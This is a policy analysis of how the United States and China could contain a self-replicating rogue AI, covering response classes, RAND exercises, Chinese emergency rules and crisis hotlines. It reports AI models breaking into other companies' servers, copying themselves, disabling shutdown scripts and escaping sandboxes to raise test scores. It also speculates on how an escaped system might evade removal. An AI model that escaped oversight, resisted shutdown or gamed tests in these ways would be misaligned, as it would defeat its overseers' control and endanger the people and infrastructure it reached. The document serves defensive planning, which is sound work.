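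The third measure is to fight the rogue system with other AI. One proposed tool, which Vermeer calls "digital vermin", would multiply across computers and use up the processing power that the rogue system needs. Another, a hunter/killer AI, would find the rogue system and remove it. The hunter/killer could run on whole data centres, which might give it a decisive advantage over a rogue system that had to search for computers to run on. But to keep up with an unrestrained opponent, it might need so much independence that people would lose control of it too.

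Vermeer thinks these tools are more likely to work than the other measures, but describes them as highly speculative. They would also have to break into every computer they cleaned. Chinese officials who found an American program spreading through their networks would struggle to distinguish it from the rogue AI.

Vermeer suggests combining the measures, with the pulse as the last resort, but doubts that even this would be enough. Vermeer concludes that unilateral action at short notice is risky and unlikely to suffice. Governments that had planned together would have other options, such as quick local, regional and national responses that do less damage than a single global one. Vermeer also concludes that prevention becomes all the more important.

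This is good evidence that the United States has no global off switch. It is weaker evidence that containment would require China's cooperation. Vermeer looked only at the worst kind of incident and only at measures with worldwide reach, so the findings do not show that the United States would fail to contain a smaller outbreak. Vermeer also does not say that China has to be one of the partners in prior planning. A plan among allies could cover most of the world's AI hardware, and might well be enough if few copies of the system had reached China.

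### Matching the response to the incident

Gruetzemacher, who peer-reviewed Vermeer's paper, also covers milder incidents and sorts responses into three classes by how much infrastructure they disrupt. Class 0 ranges from closer monitoring and isolating particular systems to shutting down a single data centre. Class 1 involves shutting down computing clusters or whole cloud regions, cutting networks and disabling robots. Class 2 involves shutting down critical infrastructure such as power and factories, and accepting catastrophic damage to prevent something worse. As a rule of thumb, authorities should move up a class only when the incident threatens about as much damage as the response would cause.

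The right response also depends on the cause of the incident. If AI systems have gone out of control by accident, for instance by reacting to one another too fast for people to follow, Gruetzemacher recommends circuit-breakers. These are automatic cut-offs that people install in advance and can reset quickly, like the rules that halt trading when share prices plunge. Against a system that is working to defeat its opponents, officials would escalate deliberately and keep each measure in place until they had confirmed that the threat was gone.

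Class 0 measures don't require cooperation from foreign governments. But for a hostile system, coordinated international action appears as early as Class 1, and Class 1 measures work only if the authorities can reach the infrastructure the system depends on. With the right legal powers, an American official can order the shutdown of a cloud region in Oregon, but not one in Guizhou, China. Gruetzemacher therefore sees a choice, when a system is entrenched in many countries, between coordinating with other states and violating their sovereignty.

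### Removing copies inside China without consent

The quietest way to violate China's sovereignty would be to hack into the hosts and delete the copies. American agencies might manage this on some machines, but they would have to do it on a very large scale to contain the system. In the two-region model, Chinese defenders removed copies at a rate of 0.2 a day, while containment required more than 0.5. If there were 10,000 copies in China, American hackers would have to make up the difference by removing about 3,000 on the first day and a similar share of the remainder every day after that.

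They would also have to find the copies, some of which might be on smuggled chips or on ordinary computers that nobody tracks.

If the United States broke into Chinese servers to delete rogue copies of the AI, Chinese security staff would find the intruders and try to remove them. They might discover the rogue copies in the process, which would help. But they might just as easily conclude that the United States had launched both the AI and the intrusion, and spend the first crucial days defending their servers against the clean-up.

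A slower route would be to build an off switch into the chips. In 2024 the Center for a New American Security, a think tank in Washington, proposed AI chips that would run only with a valid licence, so that withdrawing the licence would stop the chip wherever it was. Versions of the technology exist but would need strengthening against sophisticated attempts to bypass them. The proposal does not cover chips that China already has or makes for itself. The think tank suggests that countries with access to AI chips would have to coordinate to make sure that all cutting-edge ones had the mechanism.

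The more forceful options resemble a strategy that Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. They argue that if one country tried to dominate the world through AI, its rivals would sabotage the attempt, and that the fear of sabotage should deter everyone from trying. The sabotage could escalate in stages:

1. spying on the developers
2. covertly degrading the training of a model
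3. openly attacking data centres or their power plants by hacking
4. attacking the same targets physically
5. wider hostilities, including threats against things unrelated to AI.

Hendrycks and colleagues designed this sabotage strategy for AI projects that are still under way. A major project needs a big data centre, which is hard to hide and impossible to move, and even a six-month delay is useful to the saboteur. Once an AI system has spread, its copies are on many hosts and can move. Destroying one data centre would remove only the copies in it, and the rest would be left to multiply.

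Deterrence is also limited because it works on governments, which can call off a project if they fear the consequences. Beijing could not call off a rogue AI that it did not control. Hendrycks and colleagues count loss of control among the reasons for sabotaging a rival's project early, so their strategy might prevent an escape. But they warn that once a single powerful system is loose, "there may be no wrestling back control".

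The United States could try to threaten China into removing the copies itself. This might work if Chinese officials were able to find the copies but had been reluctant to act. Containment would still depend on China as much as it would under an agreement, because Chinese staff would have to remove the copies from Chinese machines.

Sabotage is most likely to work when a frontier model is running in one or two large Chinese data centres. These would resemble the projects that Hendrycks and colleagues have in mind, and the same cyberattacks might stop them. But the United States would be attacking some of the most valuable computers in a nuclear-armed state, probably within days and on evidence it might not want to reveal. Even for deterrence, Hendrycks and colleagues want both sides to understand the stages of escalation in advance, so that neither misreads an attack. An unannounced strike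 on rogue copies would lack that preparation.

The United States could probably remove some copies inside China without China's consent. But it very likely could not remove enough to contain a system that had spread widely there, and the attempt could start a conflict more dangerous than the outbreak.

### When acting alone would be enough

The United States and its allies would have the best chance of containing an outbreak without China if it were detected early. Hugging Face removed the agents from its systems in July without help from any government, and has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week. If a developer or its neighbours noticed an escape within hours, the copies might all still be on machines that American or allied companies could switch off, and the outbreak could end before it spread beyond those countries.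 In the two-region model, a clean-up on day 5 would probably achieve this.

How much the United States and its allies could do without China depends on where the system escapes. If it got out of a Chinese laboratory, that laboratory and the Chinese authorities would have to handle the first few days of the response. The United States might learn of the escape only when copies turned up on American servers, too late for early detection.

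The United States and its allies would also find containment easier if few machines could run the system. Colgan and colleagues think that cutting power would be most useful against a moderately dangerous system on hardware that the authorities can identify. If a model could run only in a few dozen data centres, all in friendly countries, those countries could deal with it by themselves. Today's large models probably don't meet that condition, because China has plenty of suitable hardware, and copies would have to be kept from reaching it. Future models will probably be even less likely to meet it. Running a model takes far less computing power than training it, as Colgan and colleagues point out, so the sites that could host an escaped system are smaller, more numerous and less visible than those that could train it.

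The United States could also settle for suppression, keeping the number of copies on its territory low without eliminating them. It might manage this for years with good monitoring, quick removal and some filtering at the border, and hardened infrastructure would limit the damage that copies in China could do. Many governments would probably accept this if the system mostly stole computing power and committed fraud, but a low number of copies in America would do little to reassure them if it could help to make a biological weapon.

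Suppression would also require patience. Gruetzemacher expects that a contained rogue AI might go quiet, and that people would then be strongly tempted to restore the infrastructure they had disabled. A country that kept its defences in place would have to keep paying for them while having fewer and fewer visible results to show the public.

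## What would depend on China

Once copies of an escaped system were multiplying inside China, the United States and its allies could probably keep them rare at home but could not stop them everywhere. There are three arguments that containment would then require Chinese help. First, only the Chinese authorities can lawfully shut down machines in China. Second, the people who understand the system best may work there. Third, emergency measures by one government may look to the other like an attack. The help needed from Beijing is different under each argument, and some of the arguments may hold in a given outbreak when others do not.

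### Access to machines in China

American orders have no force in a Chinese data centre, and hacking would very likely remove too few copies. So if copies are multiplying on machines in China, someone with authority over those machines has to remove the copies. In the two-region example, the removal rate had to be above 0.5 a day, which meant that the average copy survived less than two days.

The need for China's cooperation depends on where the machines running the copies are, not who uses them. An American cloud company could close the account of a Chinese customer whose copies ran in Oregon, and Malaysia would be responsible for dealing with a copy that a Chinese company hosted there. China's cooperation would also be unnecessary if an early clean-up ended the outbreak before any copies reached China.

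Someone other than a senior official could remove the copies. Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, suggest that compute providers, which rent out computing power, monitor their clusters for signs of rogue replication and cut off the hardware in an emergency. A Chinese provider that found copies on its machines could close the accounts as easily as an American one. It might do so after a tip from an American developer's security team, without either government taking part. This would work less well on hacked machines, whose owners may not know about the copy, and on smuggled chips, whose owners may want to keep them hidden. Chinese police could probably find more of these machines and chips than foreigners could, but nobody knows how many.

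The argument from access is sound, but it establishes a need for Chinese action and not for an agreement between the two governments.

### Knowledge of the system

If the system escaped from a Chinese developer, the developer's staff would have the system's test results, training details and perhaps logs of what it did before it escaped. Foreign defenders would have little of this information. DeepSeek, a leading Chinese AI company, has reportedly tested its models for the ability to copy themselves and carry out cyberattacks, but Zhang and colleagues note that it did not publish the results. They also cite a survey in which only three of thirteen Chinese developers had published any risk evaluation results.

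The argument that defenders would need China's knowledge of the model is strong for a closed Chinese model, at least until somebody abroad captures a copy to study. It is weaker for an open-weight model, because defenders anywhere can download the same weights, run them on an isolated machine and look for signatures. Foreign researchers already test Chinese models. In The Straits Times, Thorbecke's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reports that Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, bypassed a UK AI Security Institute sandbox (a closed environment for testing software) in August 2026, and that the American firm Frontier Security made the finding.

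The original developer of an open model would also be less able to help. TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), a guidance document from the committee that writes China's cybersecurity standards, lists two weaknesses of such models: other people can remove their safety mechanisms, and nobody can repair every copy at once. If somebody had modified the model before it escaped, that person might know more about it than the developer, and could live in any country.

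TC260 criticises closed models too, because their makers design the safety mechanisms alone and outsiders can hardly check them. Chinese defenders would face this problem if a system escaped from OpenAI or Anthropic, and they would need American knowledge much more than Americans would need theirs. The models that broke into other companies' systems in July were American.

Even when the knowledge is in China, the Chinese government may not have it. *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026) describes an "expertise-authority gap" in both countries, where companies, universities and specialised safety groups have much of the latest knowledge while governments have the authority to manage a national crisis. If an American diplomat asked the Chinese foreign ministry about an escaped model, the ministry would have to ask someone else. Xiao, deputy director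 of a security research centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, proposes a joint technical working group that meets regularly. Thorbecke would rather have companies and researchers exchange information directly.

Xiao also cites the Hugging Face break-in as a sign of how much international cooperation matters, because Hugging Face used a Chinese model in its response. But it ran the model without any help from China, so the episode is better evidence that open weights are useful.

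### An accident that looks like an attack

Xiao warns that governments that distrust each other may have too little time and information to tell a technical failure from a deliberate attack, and so may retaliate for an accident. A rogue AI's actions could be mistaken for an attack, and so could attempts to stop it. American programs deleting copies of the AI on Chinese servers would look like a cyberattack, and an electromagnetic pulse from a detonation in space would look like a first strike.

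Even measures at home could cause alarm. A government might isolate its military networks and take data centres offline to fight a rogue AI, but it might also do so shortly before a war.

### RAND's Robot Insurgency exercises

RAND has put this problem to American officials and analysts in an exercise called Robot Insurgency. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four runs of the exercise, held over two months starting in spring 2025. In each run, 11 to 14 people held a two-hour discussion as the Principals Committee of the National Security Council, the senior officials who advise the president in a crisis. A facilitator played the national security adviser.

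The 50 players were 7 current or former principals, 10 other current or former government staff, and 33 analysts from RAND and elsewhere. In the third run, 9 of the 12 players were junior analysts, while all 11 in the fourth were current or former officials.

In the first half, the players learned of a huge cyberattack on autonomous vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems. It had killed 26 people in Los Angeles and caused disruption across the United States, and a fictional intelligence report described similar attacks around the world. Nobody knew who was responsible. In the second half, set a week later, the players learned that uncontrolled AI agents had carried out the attack. The agents had spread through digital systems worldwide and begun taking over factories. They did not communicate, and nobody knew their goals.

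The players' advice depended on whom they suspected.

| Suspected source | Response the players favoured | Role for China |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chinese government | Treat the attack as an act of war and act forcefully to pre-empt further Chinese moves, for example in the Taiwan Strait | Adversary |
| Terrorists | Build a broad international coalition | Desirable partner |
| Rogue AI | Lock down networks quickly to stop the agents spreading | Necessary partner |

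The players thought these responses were incompatible, because the United States could hardly mobilise against China in the Taiwan Strait while working closely with Beijing to lock down networks. They therefore wanted a quick way to find out where an AI agent came from and whether its attack was an accident. They also looked for "no-regret" measures, which would be worth taking whoever was responsible. These included strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and military command systems, isolating suspect data centres, and preparing to disable dangerous robots and vehicles.

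In all four runs, players said international cooperation, including with China, would be vital against a rogue AI. They wanted a back channel to Beijing, set up in advance so that both sides would already be familiar with the threat. Players in one run pointed out that the agents would probably have compromised much of the world's telecommunications, so ordinary calls and messages might be unreliable. Many players thought the agents had spread so far that an effective response might be nearly impossible.

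The exercises are useful evidence of what American officials would want, but weaker evidence of what containment would require. The groups were small, and two-thirds of the players were analysts. Everyone played an American official, so nobody had to decide for China whether to answer the back channel. In the script, the agents had already spread around the world, so the exercises didn't test an early clean-up, which might succeed without China. The script also gave the players a confirmed cause after a week, which real officials might not get. No run compared responses with and without Chinese help.

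For a week, the players had to advise the president without knowing what had caused the crisis. During that time they considered confronting China, whose help they would want by the end of the week. They also asked for ways to deter China and other states from taking advantage of the crisis. Chinese leaders might find it hard to distinguish a show of force for that purpose from preparation for an attack.

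A week is a realistic delay. OpenAI and Hugging Face needed nine days in July, without the threat of war that could slow two governments down.

Technical evidence could also mislead the investigators. In the Palisade tests, the Claude and GPT models installed Qwen, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, on the servers they broke into. If an escaped American system did the same, investigators would find a Chinese model on many machines. They could identify the model's developer, but they could not infer from that who had released the escaped system or whether the release was deliberate.

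Cooperation with China has several levels, so the choice between cooperation and confrontation is less stark than the players made it sound. A government would find it very hard to take joint action with China while mobilising its forces. But it can put those forces on alert and still call China to say that it did not launch the agents, and such a call is most useful when the two sides are close to fighting.

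### Minutes to decide

The players in the RAND exercises had a week between their two meetings, but US and Chinese security experts warn in AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026) that real leaders might have minutes. In their scenario, an AI system tampers with one country's nuclear command network or carries out a military cyberattack, and that country's leaders must judge whether the other government ordered it.

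The experts are Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington, and Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University in Shanghai. Both have taken part in a dialogue on AI and national security that Brookings and Tsinghua University have held since 2019. They published their proposals in September 2026, ahead of a meeting between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping.

Jiang worries that one country's defensive AI could respond to suspicious activity, and that the other country could mistake the response for an attack and retaliate before anyone understood what had happened. If copies of a rogue AI caused the original activity, the two governments could end up in a conflict that neither had started.

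Sisson argues that only humans should have the authority to start AI-enabled cyberattacks on the other country's nuclear command systems or strategically important infrastructure. Jiang would forbid AI to decide on the use of nuclear weapons or to attack nuclear command systems by itself, and would add protections for energy, finance and healthcare. Jiang also wants the two countries to agree on what "meaningful human control" means, so that they cannot use the phrase for different degrees of autonomy. The idea builds on Joe Biden and Xi's November 2024 agreement that humans should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons.

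A rogue AI would not obey these rules. But if both governments followed them, and each believed that the other did, an AI attack on a command network would look more like a malfunction than a deliberate act by the other government.

Jiang also proposes a military hotline for AI incidents, which one government could use to tell the other that an operation was accidental, unauthorised or still under investigation. The last of these messages may be the most useful, because a government can know that it did not order an attack long before it knows what caused it. A government that had ordered the attack could send the same message, so the message would be more convincing with evidence, such as the developer's records of the escape.

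Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University doubts that a hotline would work quickly enough. She expects Chinese officials to avoid communicating with the United States until the top leadership has settled on a response, "which may take days if not longer". That would be far too slow for a decision about retaliation, and it would also harm a clean-up that lasted for months, though less severely. Neither government has publicly endorsed Sisson's and Jiang's proposals.

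Beijing might misread an emergency measure that reaches into China or resembles preparation for war, which is a good reason to talk to Chinese officials before taking one. Notifying them would be enough to prevent a misreading, provided that they believed the notification, so this risk doesn't show that they would also have to remove copies of the system.

### China's plans for AI emergencies

Only the argument from access, then, requires anyone in China to remove copies, and the Chinese authorities might do this without a request from abroad. They already treat AI as a possible cause of national emergencies. China's Emergency Response Law divides the handling of an emergency into four phases:

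1. prevention and preparedness
2. monitoring and early warning
3. response and rescue
4. recovery and reconstruction.

The authorities have used this system for natural disasters, serious accidents and public health incidents, as Zhang and colleagues explain. In February 2025, a new national emergency plan listed AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases as areas that require "mass monitoring and prevention". Two months later, at a Politburo study session, Xi called for systems of technical monitoring, early risk warning and emergency response for AI.

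TC260 has applied the four phases to companies that provide generative AI services. Under its September 2025 guidelines, providers should prepare for incidents, monitor continuously, respond quickly and then review their response. The guidelines sort incidents into ten categories and four levels of severity, and cover AI-generated cyberattacks and tampering with models.

Zhang and colleagues suggest additional measures in each phase for an escaped AI system. Developers and the authorities would set up channels for reporting incidents before they were needed. Compute providers would watch for copies of the system and cut them off from hardware. Afterwards, investigators would look for failures without blaming individuals, so that the people closest to the incident would speak openly. They call China's existing preparedness "underdeveloped" and find that its present rules deal mainly with harmful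 content and ordinary security problems, not catastrophes.

TC260's framework became more explicit about loss of control between its first and second editions. The first, in September 2024, said it was impossible to rule out future AI acquiring outside resources, copying itself and competing with humans for control. The second, a year later, said a sudden leap in intelligence could come first, and added preventing loss of control to its principles. China Daily (2025) reported that Wang Yingchun, a researcher at the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, called the change a "major leap" in how China thinks about governing AI.

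The third edition came out on 14 September 2026. TC260 drafted it with research institutes and companies, under the guidance of China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration, according to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026). The new edition describes models that disabled shutdown scripts to keep working, and others that broke out of isolation and entered real outside systems to improve their test scores. The account of the break-ins fits what OpenAI's agents did in July, although TC260 names no company and cites only industry reports.

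TC260 warns that such behaviour could let a model evade human intervention and raises doubts about whether people can still interrupt these systems. It wants laws, technical monitoring, risk warnings and emergency response to keep AI under human control. It also supports work on common principles for dealing with catastrophic AI risks.

The framework is guidance, not law. In an interview reproduced in 华侨网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), Wen Yuheng, a legal scholar at China University of Political Science and Law, described it as a yardstick that regulators can hold companies to. The framework makes promoting AI innovation the first priority, but also calls for giving development and safety equal weight. Officials choosing between shutting down a large cloud region and letting a few copies run would find support in it for either decision.

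The Cyberspace Administration and other agencies had already issued guidelines on AI agents in May 2026. According to The Straits Times, these require developers to get better at discovering, intervening in, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour by agents. They list "operational loss of control" among the security risks.

The closest thing to a practical test came earlier in 2026, when OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, became popular with Chinese technology companies and local governments. China's national computer emergency team warned that the agent might misunderstand its user and delete emails or important production data. Central regulators quickly restricted its use in government agencies and state-owned companies, and an industry alliance told organisations to monitor their agents and shut them down at any sign of danger.

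The episode suggests that the Chinese authorities can act quickly on a risk they recognise. But OpenClaw was a much easier problem than a rogue AI would be. Users had installed it on purpose and knew where it was, it did not hide or spread by itself, and the restrictions that Zhang and colleagues describe covered only state bodies.

### Whether China would act unasked

Beijing would have its own strong reasons to remove a rogue AI. The Communist Party wants to stay in power, and the Center for American Progress thinks the Party probably sees the greatest danger in an American laboratory rushing out a new model under pressure from competitors and investors. Hengesbaugh, in *Thought for the week*, also argues that runaway AI does not serve China's interests.

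Chinese officials have said similar things in public. In September 2026, Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, wrote that advanced American models such as Anthropic's Mythos could seriously endanger China's critical information infrastructure. A minister who believes this would not need an American request before ordering Chinese networks to remove an escaped American model. But the same belief might also make the minister quick to mistake an accidental escape for a deliberate one.

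China's self-interest would be a less reliable motive for containment if the copies there did little harm. Suppose they rented their computers, left Chinese targets alone and stole only from foreigners. The computers' owners would be earning rent, and to remove the copies the authorities would have to spend money and disrupt businesses mainly for the benefit of other countries. A system trying to avoid being stopped might behave this way deliberately. Beijing would still have some reason to act, because the system could change its behaviour at any time, but the government might not act as urgently as containment required.

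China might also clean up selectively. Its authorities would presumably protect government networks, banks and power stations before they looked for copies on rented servers or gaming computers. That order makes sense for reducing harm in China, but the neglected machines could keep sending copies abroad.

Some Chinese organisations that found a copy would not want to delete it. An escaped American frontier model would be valuable to a Chinese developer or intelligence agency, which could keep the weights on an isolated machine for study. The RAND players also thought it would be useful to capture and analyse versions of the rogue AI. Containment allows for captured copies that never run outside a secure laboratory, but eradication would require both governments to destroy their samples and to believe that the other had done so.

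Delay seems a greater danger than refusal. The Chinese authorities would probably act against a system that was visibly damaging their own networks, but they might notice it late or not know what to look for. Suppose region B in the earlier example keeps removing copies at a rate of 0.2 a day for an extra week before its defenders improve to 0.6. The number of copies grows about eightfold in that week, and the defenders need three more weeks to bring it back down to its earlier level.

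### What Beijing would need from Washington

If China would remove the copies for its own reasons, containment would require cooperation only on notification and sharing technical information. If the system came from an American developer, most of that information would have to go from the United States to China.

A warning and a reliable signature could make removal in China much faster. If Chinese defenders took ten days to find and remove the average copy, about as long as organisations typically take to detect an intrusion, their removal rate would be only 0.1 a day. To reach 0.6, they would have to cut the average to 40 hours. A warning would prompt them to start looking, and a reliable signature would let cloud companies search many machines automatically instead of waiting for someone to notice odd behaviour. With both, it seems plausible that they could get from ten days to less than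 two, although nobody has tried this with a rogue AI.

Some of this information could reach China without official contact. OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face all published accounts of the July incidents, and by September TC260 was describing similar behaviour in its framework. Publication alone would be too slow in a fast outbreak. Hugging Face published its account only after it had rebuilt its machines, and Anthropic's earliest case dated from April. Publishing could also warn an adversarial system that defenders had found a way to recognise it. A private message would avoid this unless a recipient leaked it.

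American companies would worry that sharing a signature for detecting the system would reveal trade secrets. But once a copy was running in China, anyone there who captured it would have the whole model, which would reveal far more than a signature. The worry would be more reasonable if Chinese defenders had not yet found a copy, because they could use the signature to find one. It would also be reasonable to withhold details of the software flaws the system used to break into computers, since these would be useful for other attacks. But defenders would need to know enough to patch the flaws, and a good description of a patch often reveals the flaw.

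If the system escaped from a Chinese laboratory, Washington would depend on Beijing for the same information. Incident-reporting rules would not necessarily help, because developers report to the authorities in their own country. California, for example, requires large developers to notify the state government within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Chinese rules also require incident reporting, so regulators in Beijing might know of an escape days before anyone in Washington did.

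Xiao suggests the relevant agencies in both countries start by naming emergency contact points, which could grow into a fuller system of crisis communication. Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, also want the two governments to develop their channels before a crisis. The incident channel that Washington and Beijing announced in September could carry a warning within minutes, but only after someone in Beijing decided to send it.

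## How distrust and competition could prevent cooperation

A warning about an escaped AI system helps only if one government decides to send it and the other believes it. Both the United States and China have reasons to withhold a warning and to doubt one they receive. Each is trying to stay ahead in AI and suspects that the other's safety proposals are partly attempts to gain an advantage. Much of this distrust is a good argument against a joint plan for fighting an outbreak, but a weaker one against warnings.

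### What officials and state media said in 2026

Bessent, who leads the American side of the AI talks, is sceptical of China but supports dialogue. In November, two months after saying that the Chinese would not pause AI development, he told an audience in New York that the two countries should "harbor no illusions" about their differences, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). In the same speech he presented the dialogue with Beijing as a way to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". Chhabra (2025), testifying to the Senate for Anthropic, took a harder line, saying that the Chinese Communist Party "does not seek complementarity or coexistence". Anyone who accepts that would expect Beijing to treat an American outbreak as an opportunity.

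On 30 August, Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with China's state broadcaster CCTV, set out conditions for the US-China AI talks. Bloomberg's *China Rebukes Anthropic, Sets Terms for Key US-China AI Dialogue* (2026) notes that officials often use the account to signal policy. The account demanded that the two countries jointly draw a line between "genuine security threats and mere technological competition". It also wanted proof that American companies would face the same rules on safety, disclosure and audits. It described American proposals for control as "an attempt to make China accept an order partly defined by American companies".

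Two weeks later Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, warned in an essay that a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the internet within six to twelve months. He wanted China to cooperate in a global slowdown and the United States to keep restricting chip sales to China. The state-run Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook". Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesperson, said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt the governance of AI, according to ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026).

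However, Guo was answering a question about a policy essay and might respond differently to a report of an actual escape. The News International's *Does China agree with US AI safety fears?* (2026) quotes Gabriel Wagner, a researcher who sees "more common ground than people might assume" between Amodei and the Chinese government. American leaders have been dismissive too. Trump called fears of extinction from AI a "hoax" in September, and in October Bessent criticised "alarmism" but said more cooperation with China would be desirable, according to International Business Times' *Treasury Secretary Bessent Seeks To Calm AI Concerns* (2026).

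### The dispute over distillation

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one, which transfers some of the stronger model's abilities without its weights. Before Trump and Xi met in May, the White House issued a memorandum accusing mainly Chinese actors of "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" to distill American models, as Fudan University recounts. The dispute escalated in July, when Moonshot released Kimi K3 and White House officials accused Chinese companies of copying. Bessent raised the possibility of sanctions, and China's Commerce Ministry responded by threatening "all necessary measures", according to The Next Web.

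In September the FBI and two other American agencies described the Chinese developers' efforts as "aggressive, malicious". China's Commerce Ministry called the accusations groundless, said that many AI companies use distillation, and accused the United States of pursuing a monopoly. Lu Chuanying of Tongji University in Shanghai argues, in an article carried by East View Press, that such accusations are meant to bring about sanctions and protect American companies' market share.

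The dispute has already reduced contact between the two countries. In July, Chinese technology companies refused to meet advisers to the US Congress who arrived just as Washington was accusing Moonshot, according to Razdan (2026), in *Chinese tech firms' 'snub' to US Congress advisers highlights growing AI caution*. These companies employ many of the people who would know most about an escaped Chinese model.

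But the accusations did not stop the two governments from discussing an alert system in September, according to *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026). So the dispute seems to be a bigger obstacle to technical sharing than to notification. Anthropic believes that Alibaba used thousands of fake accounts to imitate its model. An American company that believes this of a Chinese rival will not readily help the rival's government find a complete copy of its model.

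### False and late warnings

Xiao lists erroneous warnings among the AI failures that one government could mistake for hostile behaviour by the other. For example, American officials might report an escape that had not happened, and Chinese companies might shut down computing clusters unnecessarily. A government could also deliberately send a false warning to interrupt a rival's work or to see which networks the rival searched first.

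A government can act on a warning without fully believing it. Suppose that searching for copies of the AI system costs a hundredth as much as the damage the search would prevent if the warning were true. The search is then worthwhile if the warning is more than 1% likely to be true. Shutting down a cloud region might cost half as much as the damage it would prevent, so the warning would have to be more than 50% likely to be true. A government could therefore start searching after a warning that came without evidence, and wait for evidence before shutting anything down. Officials would start to ignore warnings if false alarms became frequent, but serious AI incidents have so far been rare enough that this is a distant problem.

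Whether Chinese officials believed a warning would also depend on who sent it. Chinese state media have attacked Anthropic more than any other American company, so they might suspect that a warning from Anthropic was another argument for slowing China down. The same evidence might be more persuasive from the US government, or from a company such as Hugging Face that had been a victim.

A late warning would usually be better than none, because it could speed up the rest of the clean-up, but if the recipient has already decided that it is under attack, the warning may look like an excuse. Speed is a bigger problem for joint action. In *China and America must get serious about AI Risk*, Sullivan (2026), who was Joe Biden's national security adviser, describes the Chinese as "inherently sceptical" of American proposals to reduce risk. He writes that the one-sentence commitment of November 2024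 to human control over nuclear weapons took more than a year to negotiate. At that pace, the two governments could not negotiate a timetable for shutting down data centres during an outbreak, so they would need to agree on one beforehand.

### Exposing secrets and weaknesses

Even people who want more cooperation worry about what the other side would learn. The Center for American Progress wants both countries to publish their research on keeping AI under control, but thinks American companies are fully entitled to guard their other technology.

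Beijing has a similar worry about its weaknesses. In July, former American officials argued that AI safety talks would give Washington valuable insight into Beijing's advances, risks and vulnerabilities (Chow 2026, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*). They meant this as a reason for Americans to support the talks, but it could also give Chinese officials a reason to avoid them. A government that reported copies of the AI system in its power grid would show a rival that the grid can be broken into.

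Chinese officials also distrust American software. Yuyuan Tantian (2026) repeated an accusation by China's industry ministry that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, could send users' location and identity data abroad without their consent. Alibaba banned its staff from using Claude after a Chinese government database listed a backdoor, according to Xiao. If Anthropic offered a program for finding copies of an escaped Claude model, Chinese companies would probably refuse to run it. They would have less reason to refuse a list of file signatures and network addresses, because their engineers could check it and add it to their own tools.

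Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* recommends limiting exchanges to narrowly defined risks that the two sides can treat as technical problems, and sharing methods such as testing protocols. The Center for American Progress goes further, arguing that the United States might gain from publishing some safety research even if China published nothing, because the research would make Chinese models less likely to escape control. Similarly, during an outbreak, an American detection signature that helped clear Chinese servers would also reduce the number of copies reaching the United States.

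These replies work well for signatures but poorly for the full design of a model, which defenders can often do without.

### Safety talks as a way to slow a rival

Washington and Beijing each fear agreeing to limits that would hold back only their own side. Bessent expects that China would continue developing AI if the United States paused. *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China* (Thorbecke, 2026) reports that in July Xi said AI must stay under human control, but also opposed "placing one country's security over that of others". Washington has justified blacklists and export controls on national security grounds, and Thorbecke thinks Chinese officials fear that AI safety could become another such justification.

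The fear has some basis, because Amodei's essay proposed both cooperating with China and keeping it behind. ABC News quotes Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute asking what cooperation on safety would look like if the United States also restricted China's access to computing power.

If an AI system escaped, Washington could warn China while still refusing to sell it advanced chips, because the warning would not require any chips. Negotiators have already kept the two subjects separate once. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that chip controls were not part of the discussion when Bessent proposed the alert system on 20 September.

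Yuyuan Tantian's first condition would even help in this case, since an uncontrolled AI system breaking into hospitals is clearly a security threat. The Center for American Progress wants the two governments to agree on a narrow definition of such threats and widen it later. It also thinks the United States already meets much of the second condition. Washington has restricted releases of American models but not of Chinese open-weight ones, and Illinois will require independent audits of frontier developers from 2028.

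Joint action would bring the objection back, because a common plan might require both countries to switch off computing clusters for weeks. Companies could not train new models on those clusters in the meantime, so the shutdown would amount to a pause for them. If the plan called for longer shutdowns in China because more copies of the AI survived there, Chinese officials might suspect that Washington had exaggerated the number of copies. American officials would suspect Beijing of the same if most of the shutdowns were in the United States, which might well happen because most of the hardware is there. Equal shutdowns would seem fairer, but would waste effort in one country and might do too little in the other.

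### Checking the other side's clean-up

If Beijing announced that no copies of the AI system were left in China, American officials would want to know whether this was true before they relaxed their own defences. Chinese officials would want the same assurance about America.

Sullivan points out that inspectors can count missiles and warheads, but would find it far harder to count algorithms or work out everything an algorithm can do. Sun, a Chinese scholar cited on military AI in Fudan Development Institute's *AI risks come to fore amid standoff with Anthropic*, says that commercial confidentiality and national security also hinder outside checks.

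Scher and Thiergart studied how the United States and China might verify an agreement on AI development. They think monitoring every running copy of a model would be difficult, because inspectors would have to know everywhere it runs. They see promise in securing the weights so that they never leave one data centre, and monitoring that site closely. This would not help after an escape, because the weights would already have left. Most of the other methods they describe need years of research, although physical inspections could begin at once if governments allowed them. Neither government seems likely to admit the other's inspectors to its data centres during a crisis.

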